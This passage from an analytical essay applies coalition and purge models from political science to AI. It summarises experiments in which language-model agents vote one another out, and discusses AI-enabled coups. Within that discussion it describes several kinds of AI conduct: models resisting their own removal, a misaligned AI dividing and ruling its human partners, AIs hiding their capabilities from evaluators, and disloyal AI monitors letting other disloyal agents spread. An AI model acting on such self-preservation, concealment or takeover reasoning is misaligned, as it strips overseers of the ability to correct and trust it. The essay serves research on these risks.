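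The same difficulty affects data on institutions. According to Boix and Svolik, between 80% and 90% of dictatorships had at least one political party from 1950 to 1990, and the share with a legislature fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s. Even dictatorships with neither often had a ruling council or a politburo. So most dictators governed alongside some formal body, but that doesn't show that they shared power with it, since even Stalin had a Politburo throughout his rule.

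A fair test of Tullock's conjecture would follow juntas from the day they took power and record who could appoint officers, command troops and dismiss colleagues. Researchers would have to record this before anyone knew who won. Otherwise they would tend to call the survivors strong because they survived, and the model would seem to explain every outcome.

Even good data might not distinguish between the theories. If many juntas ended in personal rule, their members could have been impatient, as in the junta article, or one man could have gained power in steps his allies failed to notice, as in Svolik's model. The two explanations differ in the order of events. An impatient junta can start purging while its members' powers are unchanged, whereas in Svolik's model the balance of power shifts before the allies lose control of the dictator.

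### Language models that vote one another out

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into games where players can remove one another. These experiments are easy to repeat, so an experimenter can change one sentence of the instructions and run the same vote again. None reproduces the 2008 game, but some show whether a group of models removes anyone and how it chooses whom to remove.

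*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm 2026) describes the experiment closest to a ruling group making its own rules. Five agents running on the same language model fish from a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if it runs short and has no savings. The agents write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law can fine members, move savings between them or expel someone. Before each vote, the agents see a preview of what the law would do.

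In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 units per round, enough for exactly four agents. The 2008 procedure, applied to five players with equal votes, also gives a final group of four. By both calculations, the agents should therefore remove one agent and stop there.

The agents seldom did. They often proposed removals, but in the harshest version only 3.4% of them won a majority. The group reached the last round without anyone starving in one of 40 runs (2.5%). When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every removal passed, yet only 15% of the groups succeeded, perhaps because many removals came too late.

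Rehm's results suggest that agents voted no because of how the choice was presented, whereas the model would attribute those votes to fear of a second purge. Rehm put versions of one removal law from an earlier run to a vote about 2,400 times. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing the agents the full program did not close the gap, although most of them then described the removal in their own words. Players who judged a law only by who would remain at the end would have had much less reason to treat the two versions so differently.

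In seven of eight language models, an agent was less willing to support its own bill when the preview showed that it would be the victim. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, approved its own bill 85% of the time when the bill removed someone else and 3% of the time when the bill removed Qwen's own agent. But in a separate test, adding one sentence of framing raised support for self-removal from 2.5% to 91%. In the 2008 model, every player always prefers to be in the ruling group, and these agents meet that assumption only under some instructions.

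Letting the agents reason longer before acting also raised the success rate in the harshest version, from 2.5% to 27.5%. They proposed and passed more removals, and all 11 successful groups had removed someone. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start instead produced the same increase, but removal proposals almost disappeared, and all five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful groups. Longer reasoning moved these agents toward expelling a member, while experience moved the Hawaii students toward keeping everyone, and both shifts brought the groups closer to the size that the 2008 procedure selects.

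Rehm's agents all ran on the same model. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed up to five model families in groups of nine to 25 agents. In each round of their Exclusion game, every agent voted to remove one of the others, and an agent was removed if it received about two-thirds of the votes. The agents' one shared goal was to shrink the group to a set size before time ran out, and none gained anything by surviving.

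When agents could see which family each player belonged to, they mostly agreed with members of their own. Del Giudice and colleagues scored how closely the voting blocs matched the labels, from zero (no relation) to one (a perfect match). The score was 0.55 to 0.76 with true labels, 0.55 to 0.69 when the experimenters shuffled the labels to make them false, and at most 0.08 without labels. The agents were following the label itself, since false labels had nearly the same effect as true ones.

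Because survival earned nothing in this game, it provides little evidence about whether farsighted players avoid dangerous partners. But it suggests that players may also choose partners who carry the same label. In the 2008 model, A, B and C unite against D because of their powers alone. If players also trust those who share their label, a coalition that is unstable in the model might form anyway, and a stable one might fail because its members belong to different camps.

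In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) found a weaker preference of this kind in a game modeled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Across 999 games with 49 models, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from its own company than voters from other companies were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and too small to detect for Anthropic's.

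The players had anonymous names, so the voters may have recognized a familiar style or preferred arguments like those they would have made themselves. Murphy warns that the stakes are low and that behavior may differ when more depends on the result. Unlike a purged general, every victim also gets a vote at the end under the rules, so a finalist who has broken too many promises needs the votes of people he betrayed.

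How often language models keep promises varies widely between games. *SocialGym* (2026) includes two elimination games in which players can declare alliances. GPT-5-mini stood by a declared ally in 98% of 322 checks, and GPT-4o in 83% of 23. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate freely and then move armies as they please. The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept promises of defense and neutrality more often.

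The two studies tested different models and counted broken promises differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone. But it is a reason not to predict how a model will treat its partners in one contest from its record in another. In Diplomacy, models were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbors, the players best placed to be early allies and later rivals. General B is likewise well placed to be General A's early ally and later rival.

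## What do the models predict for a faction and an AI that take power together?

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out his coup. A few people could also have exclusive access to the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

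Most of these scenarios involve AI that does what its masters want. But the three also warn that a group might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to share its aims. The coup might succeed until the systems seized power themselves. Davidson has also suggested that a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could divide and rule, gaining influence by offering ambitious people more power.

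The nearest published model, in Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), covers bargaining between humans and AI but not purges. The calculations below apply the earlier coalition models to made-up values for power and are not published results. In them, an AI counts as wanting something if it reliably acts as though it does, which is also how Mohseni defines preferences.

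### The AI as a single partner

Suppose a faction has power 3, the rest of society 4 and an AI 5, and majority rule applies. The faction and the AI together hold 8 of the 12 units, enough to remove the rest of society from power. The AI would then hold 5 of the remaining 8 units and could remove the faction. The faction's share of the spoils would rise from 25% to 38% and then fall to zero. Like General A, a farsighted faction therefore refuses the alliance, and all three players stay in power.

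The faction might accept because it underrates the AI. If it thinks the AI has a power of only 2.5, it expects to be the stronger partner and to remove the AI later. But a farsighted AI with a power of 2.5 would foresee this and refuse. If the AI agrees to the plot, the faction should suspect that the AI is stronger than it looks, although the AI might instead be shortsighted or not mind being removed.

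Impatience could also lead the faction to accept. By the formula for three generals, it joins if its discount factor is below one third, which is society's share of the total power. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, it joins only if it expects to rule with the AI for more than about ten years. Conspirators who already fear arrest have less to lose. If they expect a 60% chance of surviving each year whatever they do, they join if they expect to rule with the AI for a little over two years.

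The third possible reason is trust in a high winning threshold. If winning takes 65% of the power, the faction and the AI can still remove society because they hold 67%, but the AI can't then remove the faction because it holds only 63% of the pair's power. The faction loses this protection if the AI's power grows from 5 to 5.6, since the AI then has more than 65% of the pair's power and can rule alone.

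Suppose instead that the faction and the AI start with equal power, and that the AI's power then doubles every period while the faction's stays fixed. The earlier limit on the ratio of two partners' powers determines how many doublings the pair survives.

| Winning threshold | Largest safe ratio of AI to faction | Doublings the pair survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 | 6 |
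| 99.9% | 999 | 9 |

At a threshold of two-thirds, the AI has exactly two-thirds of the pair's power after one doubling, which is not enough. After the second doubling it has 80% and can remove the faction. Each extra nine in the threshold, such as going from 90% to 99%, delays the removal by only three periods.

Growth also weakens the case for refusing, because if the AI will grow whatever the faction does, refusing only postpones the faction's loss. In the first example, the AI needs power above 7 to defeat the faction and society together, and one doubling takes it from 5 to 10.

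The faction and society could remove the AI first, since they have 7 of the 12 units. Society would then hold 4 of the remaining 7 and could remove the faction. If a working constitution let courts bind society to spare the faction, the two could safely act together, like generals A and B when they could form a binding party. The faction would then get 43% of the spoils, up from its present 25%. A group that destroys the courts to seize power loses this option.

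Mohseni finds a related result for humanity as a whole. In a two-period version of the model, humans can halt development of a more capable AI after the first period. They do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. A credible promise of better terms would prevent this loss, but it would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore advises building such commitments while humans can still halt the AI.

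### A partner with almost no upper limit

Luo's model can also be applied to a growing AI, with the AI as the ruler, since it is the partner that can grow, and the faction as the opposition. Power again means the chance of winning a fight. The earlier result about very high limits implies that if neither hardware nor electricity supply keeps the AI from becoming almost unbeatable, no agreed ceiling on its power can hold.

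That does not always mean war. The next table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with a physical limit of 99%.

| AI's present chance of winning a fight | What the faction does |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | It accepts payments and lets the AI grow |
| About 17% to 84% | It fights as soon as it can |
| Above about 84% | It accepts small payments |

In the first row, the faction does not fight, for the same reason the opposition did not fight when the ruler's limit was 90%. The faction could lose its power without any conflict.

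Faster growth makes early conflict more likely. If the AI gets a chance to grow in 30% of the periods when the faction cannot fight, instead of 10%, the upper limit of the first row falls from 17% to about 8%.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) lets either side start a fight, whereas only the faction can in the previous model. Humans choose to trust the AI or strike first, and the AI chooses to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by attacking people who trust it, peace is not an equilibrium. If it would lose, there are two equilibria, one in which neither side attacks and one in which both do. The AI's gain from fighting rises when it expects a human attack, so a faction that fears an attack could provoke one by preparing to shut the AI down.

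### One AI or many players?

The members of a faction may turn on one another. Suppose three people with powers 3, 4 and 5 rule together, and an AI joins them. If the AI's power is 10, it is in the same position as General D in the earlier example, and all three people unite to remove it. If its power is 13, it rules alone.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* proposes tracking such changes through decisive coalitions, the groups able to determine an outcome. Its metrics include the size and membership of minimal decisive coalitions, which stop being decisive if any member leaves. In the example, these change as follows.

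| AI's power | Minimal winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| No AI | Any two people |
| 10 | The AI and any one person, or all three people |
| 13 | The AI alone |

At a power of 10, the AI already belongs to three of the four minimal coalitions, even though the 2008 model predicts that the AI will be removed, so the count is useful as a warning. The humans can still win without the AI, but only if all three act together.

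Like the newcomers in the earlier table, a weaker AI can do better. With a power of 4.5, it helps the two weaker people remove the strongest. The AI then faces people with powers 3 and 4, so it can rule alone once its own power exceeds 7, rather than the 12 it would have had to exceed against all three. This is a small example of Davidson's divide-and-rule strategy. The two people who join the AI each get a larger share for a while, but they remove the person they would later have needed to resist it.

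They would refuse if they expected the AI to grow that much. In the 2008 model, powers are permanent, so the players foresee purges but not the danger from the AI's growth.

With AI systems, it can also be unclear how many players there are. Suppose two people with powers 3 and 4 face two AI agents with powers 4.8 and 5.2. If the agents always act as one, they have 10 of the 17 units of power and take over. If each agent acts in its own interest, the weaker one refuses to take over with the stronger, because the stronger would remove it afterwards. It joins the two people instead, and the three of them remove the stronger agent.

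| How the agents behave | Who rules |
|---|---|
| As one player | The AI agents |
| As two independent players | Both people and the weaker agent |

Whether agents run on the same model does not determine which case applies. Copies given different tasks and instructions might pursue different ends, while agents from different companies might find a way to bind themselves to one another. Heitzig notes that software agents can do this easily by placing collateral in escrow, posting a bond that they forfeit if they leave, or letting a shared protocol carry out the agreement. He also warns that agents could form a coalition that is efficient for its members but acts as a cartel toward everyone else. In the 2008 model, two agents who could bind themselves to each other would count as one player with a power of 10.

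A shared identity might also help agents trust one another, as the voting blocs in the Exclusion game suggest. But that game does not show whether agents would stay loyal once one of them could gain everything by betraying the others.

### An AI that serves one person

In many coup scenarios the AI has no aims of its own, and its power counts as part of its controller's. Suppose three people with powers 3, 4 and 5 rule together, and the one with 4 gains sole control of an AI with a power of 10. He now has 14 of the 22 units of power and can purge both colleagues. In his place, the one with 5 would need a loyal AI with a power of just over 2 to do the same, and the one with 3 would need one with just over 6.

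The prospect of a loyal AI could break up the group of three before any member has one. The weakest member normally refuses to join a purge for fear of being next. But if he expects a colleague to get a loyal AI next year, he will lose his place anyway, so he may prefer a few months in a ruling pair to waiting.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same change for a dictator who needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. A fully loyal automated army and police force would remove that need. Forethought adds that he could then replace even his closest allies. If an AI system were both loyal and competent, a ruler would also no longer face the trade-off between the two that Egorov and Sonin describe for human deputies.

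*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on virtues like sacrifice and loyalty to the Party, which machines can only simulate. The paper predicts that autonomous systems will develop in ways that leave these regimes unable to align or punish them. The regimes would also have to deal with many citizens who had lost their jobs to AI.

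In the coalition model, much depends on whether the master keeps control of the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which somebody gains control of a superintelligent system and uses it to overturn any political or military authority. A hacker or an engineer might do this through a backdoor, a hidden way into the system. Suppose an engineer with almost no power of his own takes over the AI, which has power 10. If the three rulers are still together, they have 12 units and can remove him, but if the master has already purged his colleagues, the master has only his own 4 and loses.

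He faces the same danger if the AI was never loyal. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive orders an unmonitored AI to make the company's later systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. The story assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend but have trouble checking which goals it has. AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between these assumptions. It also points out that an AI that serves the executive looks almost the same from outside as one that exploits him and later turns on him. The executive may therefore need to be unreasonably confident before he acts, which might deter him.

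The ruler with a power of 4 has a third of the spoils in the original group. If he cares only about his average share, he gains from purging his colleagues whenever the chance that the AI is loyal exceeds one in three. If sole rule is worth only 10% more to him than his present position, that chance must exceed about 91%. Doubts about the AI are therefore least likely to deter greedy people, who are the easiest to deter with punishment that takes everything from them.

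The AI agents must also stay loyal as they are copied. In Mohseni's model of competing AI variants, an aligned variant gives humans part of its resources, a misaligned one keeps everything, and variants spread in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty for misalignment is smaller than the share that aligned ones give away. The same reasoning applies to an AI workforce meant to serve one man. Suppose loyal agents pass him 20% of what they control, while monitors catch disloyal agents half the time and confiscate 80% of their resources. Disloyal agents then lose 40% on average, more than the 20% that loyal agents give up, so disloyal agents die out.

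But if he draws the monitors from the same workforce, disloyal monitors catch nobody, so the expected loss falls as disloyalty spreads. Once more than half of the agents are disloyal, the expected loss drops below 20% and disloyal agents take over. Human monitors would avoid this, but a man who has just seized power may find few people he can trust with the job.

### When nobody knows how strong the AI is

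The coalition models assume that every player knows everyone's power. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such shared knowledge is especially unlikely between humans and AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyze the same information differently.

A modest error in estimating an AI's power can be fatal to the people who try to remove it. Three people with powers 3, 4 and 5 can remove an AI if its power is between 5 and 12. If they estimate its power at 10 but could be wrong by a quarter in either direction, its true power may be as high as 12.5, in which case they would lose the fight.

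The AI may also have a reason to understate its power to the people. If its power is 10 but seems to be 4.5, two of them will help it remove the third, and it can then overpower them by 10 to 7. Mohseni finds a similar incentive in a model where humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding, all of them hide what they can do. An AI hides if it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing to run multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and evaluators catch 60% of attempts, the AI will hide whenever it would lose less than 40 by doing so.

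Mohseni points out that aligned AIs would also hide their capabilities if they valued their own continuation, so concealment does not reveal an AI's aims. A faction that catches its AI deliberately underperforming on a test learns that the AI is more capable than it seemed, but not whether it is disloyal.

### Would a stronger AI want the faction gone?

The human faction might be worth keeping if it supplies something the AI needs, a possibility the 2008 model leaves out. In the pair with powers 3 and 5, the faction receives 37.5% of the spoils, so the AI gains from removing the faction only if it can produce more than 62.5% of the present total on its own.

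Similarly, Mohseni's model gives the AI a level of independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without humans. If it could produce 70% alone, human help accounts for the other 30%, and an AI that does not care about humans will leave them at most 30% of the resources. This limit is zero if the AI is fully independent. Greater capability alone does not change the limit, because it raises the AI's output with and without humans in the same proportion.

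Humans can also gain leverage by threatening to impose costs on the AI. Without any concern for them, the AI leaves them at least as well off as they were before AI only if

share they need < 1 − independence + cost they can impose,

where the cost is a fraction of the AI's potential output. A faction that could destroy a data center worth 20% of that output might keep up to 20% of the resources even after the AI no longer needed its work. If the AI's output grew tenfold, the same data center would be worth only 2%.

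The faction also has to be hard to replace. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have without an agreement, however much the AI depends on the input. A group with sole control of the chip factories is in a stronger position than one politician among many who could sign the same decrees, at least until the AI can build its own factories.

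An AI might spare its partners because it cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much weight a fully independent AI must give to human welfare for humans to stay as well off as before. That weight depends on how much the AI could have done with the resources it gives up. If humans need a tenth of the resources, the formula gives these minimum weights.

| AI's output per unit of resources | Minimum weight on human welfare |
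|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The exact percentages depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The rise toward 100% depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable, so more resources always help it, and help it more as it becomes more capable. An AI that wanted only a fixed amount would have much less reason to take what the faction has. Mohseni accepts this and adds that the premise could be false.

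*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that is stronger than humans and decides whether to trade with them or steal from them. If humans can move between rival AIs, one that steals too much loses its victims to a competitor, which limits how much even an acquisitive AI would take. A faction might have a similar defense if several AIs competed for its help, but it would not if it had handed all its computers to a single AI.

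### Purges that do not last and outsiders who still matter

The 2008 model assumes that elimination is permanent. This fits a murdered politician better than a deleted AI, because a copy of the AI may survive on a computer that nobody has found. Suppose people with powers 3, 4 and 5 remove an AI with a power of 10, and a copy later returns with a power of 13. The copy is stronger than their combined power of 12, so they lose, although the model ends with their victory. Members of the faction cannot return after being killed, so they bear most of the risk of a permanent loss.

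On the other hand, the AI may not need to remove its partners. It could leave the faction's leader in office, because foreign governments prefer to deal with a human, and stop following his advice. This outcome would fit Piccione and Razin's model of ranks better than a purge would. Mohseni compares it to domestication, in which the weaker species survives on the stronger one's terms. The comparison is only slightly reassuring for a faction, since the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

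A further assumption is that people outside the ruling group have no influence. If society instead keeps its 4 units of power after the faction and the AI push it out of government, the AI needs more than half of the original 12 units to remove the faction. It has only 5, so the faction is safer as long as society would resist.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power after widespread discontent made the country hard to run. Sufficiently advanced AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate. If it did, the faction would also lose the protection that outsiders give it.

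Outsiders may also fail to act. Davidson argues that if 10% of a military is secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% does nothing by default in a crisis, the 10% can be enough. He cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that soldiers mainly try to end up on the winning side. A small group can therefore win by convincing everyone that it has already won. The 2008 model can represent this if the total includes only the people who would fight.

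The faction would want society to be passive during the coup, but that could leave the faction without protection from the AI. If fear and confusion cut society's effective power from 4 to 1, society and the faction's 3 units add up to only 4. The AI has 5, so it can take over without the faction's help. Society is too weak to protect the faction whenever society's effective power is below 2.

### Do present AI systems have aims of their own?

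The most important choice in these examples is whether to count an AI as a player or add its power to someone else's. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes two ways to model the relationship between people and AI. If the AI is a tool, the relationship is a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf and may do so badly. As AI systems become more autonomous, it increasingly becomes a game between players with separate interests.

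Some evidence supports treating present AI systems as players. Most of the language models that Rehm tested were reluctant to vote for their own removal. Mohseni cites several studies in which AI systems acted as if they pursued goals, including some that their developers did not intend. A purge model requires only this kind of behavior, so an AI that reliably resists removal and acquires power when it can would endanger its partner whether or not the AI has experiences or desires.

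The case against is that instructions easily change this behavior in the agents, whereas a general's wish to stay alive doesn't depend on his orders. When Rehm added a note about duty to the community, agents' willingness to accept their own removal rose by about 36 percentage points, while their willingness to remove a peer changed by only 6. An instruction to act in their own interest made them 13 points more willing to remove a peer and 14 points less willing to accept their own removal.

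These agents were playing a fishing game, and their votes may be weak evidence of how a system would behave if it controlled real weapons or had worked toward one goal for months. But the results suggest that a prompt can change the number of players. An agent that accepts removal when told to is closer to a tool, and its power belongs to whoever writes its instructions, though the same agent may behave like a rival under other instructions.

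An AI that follows instructions so readily is less likely to turn on a faction for reasons of its own, but anyone who gains access to its instructions could use it against the faction.
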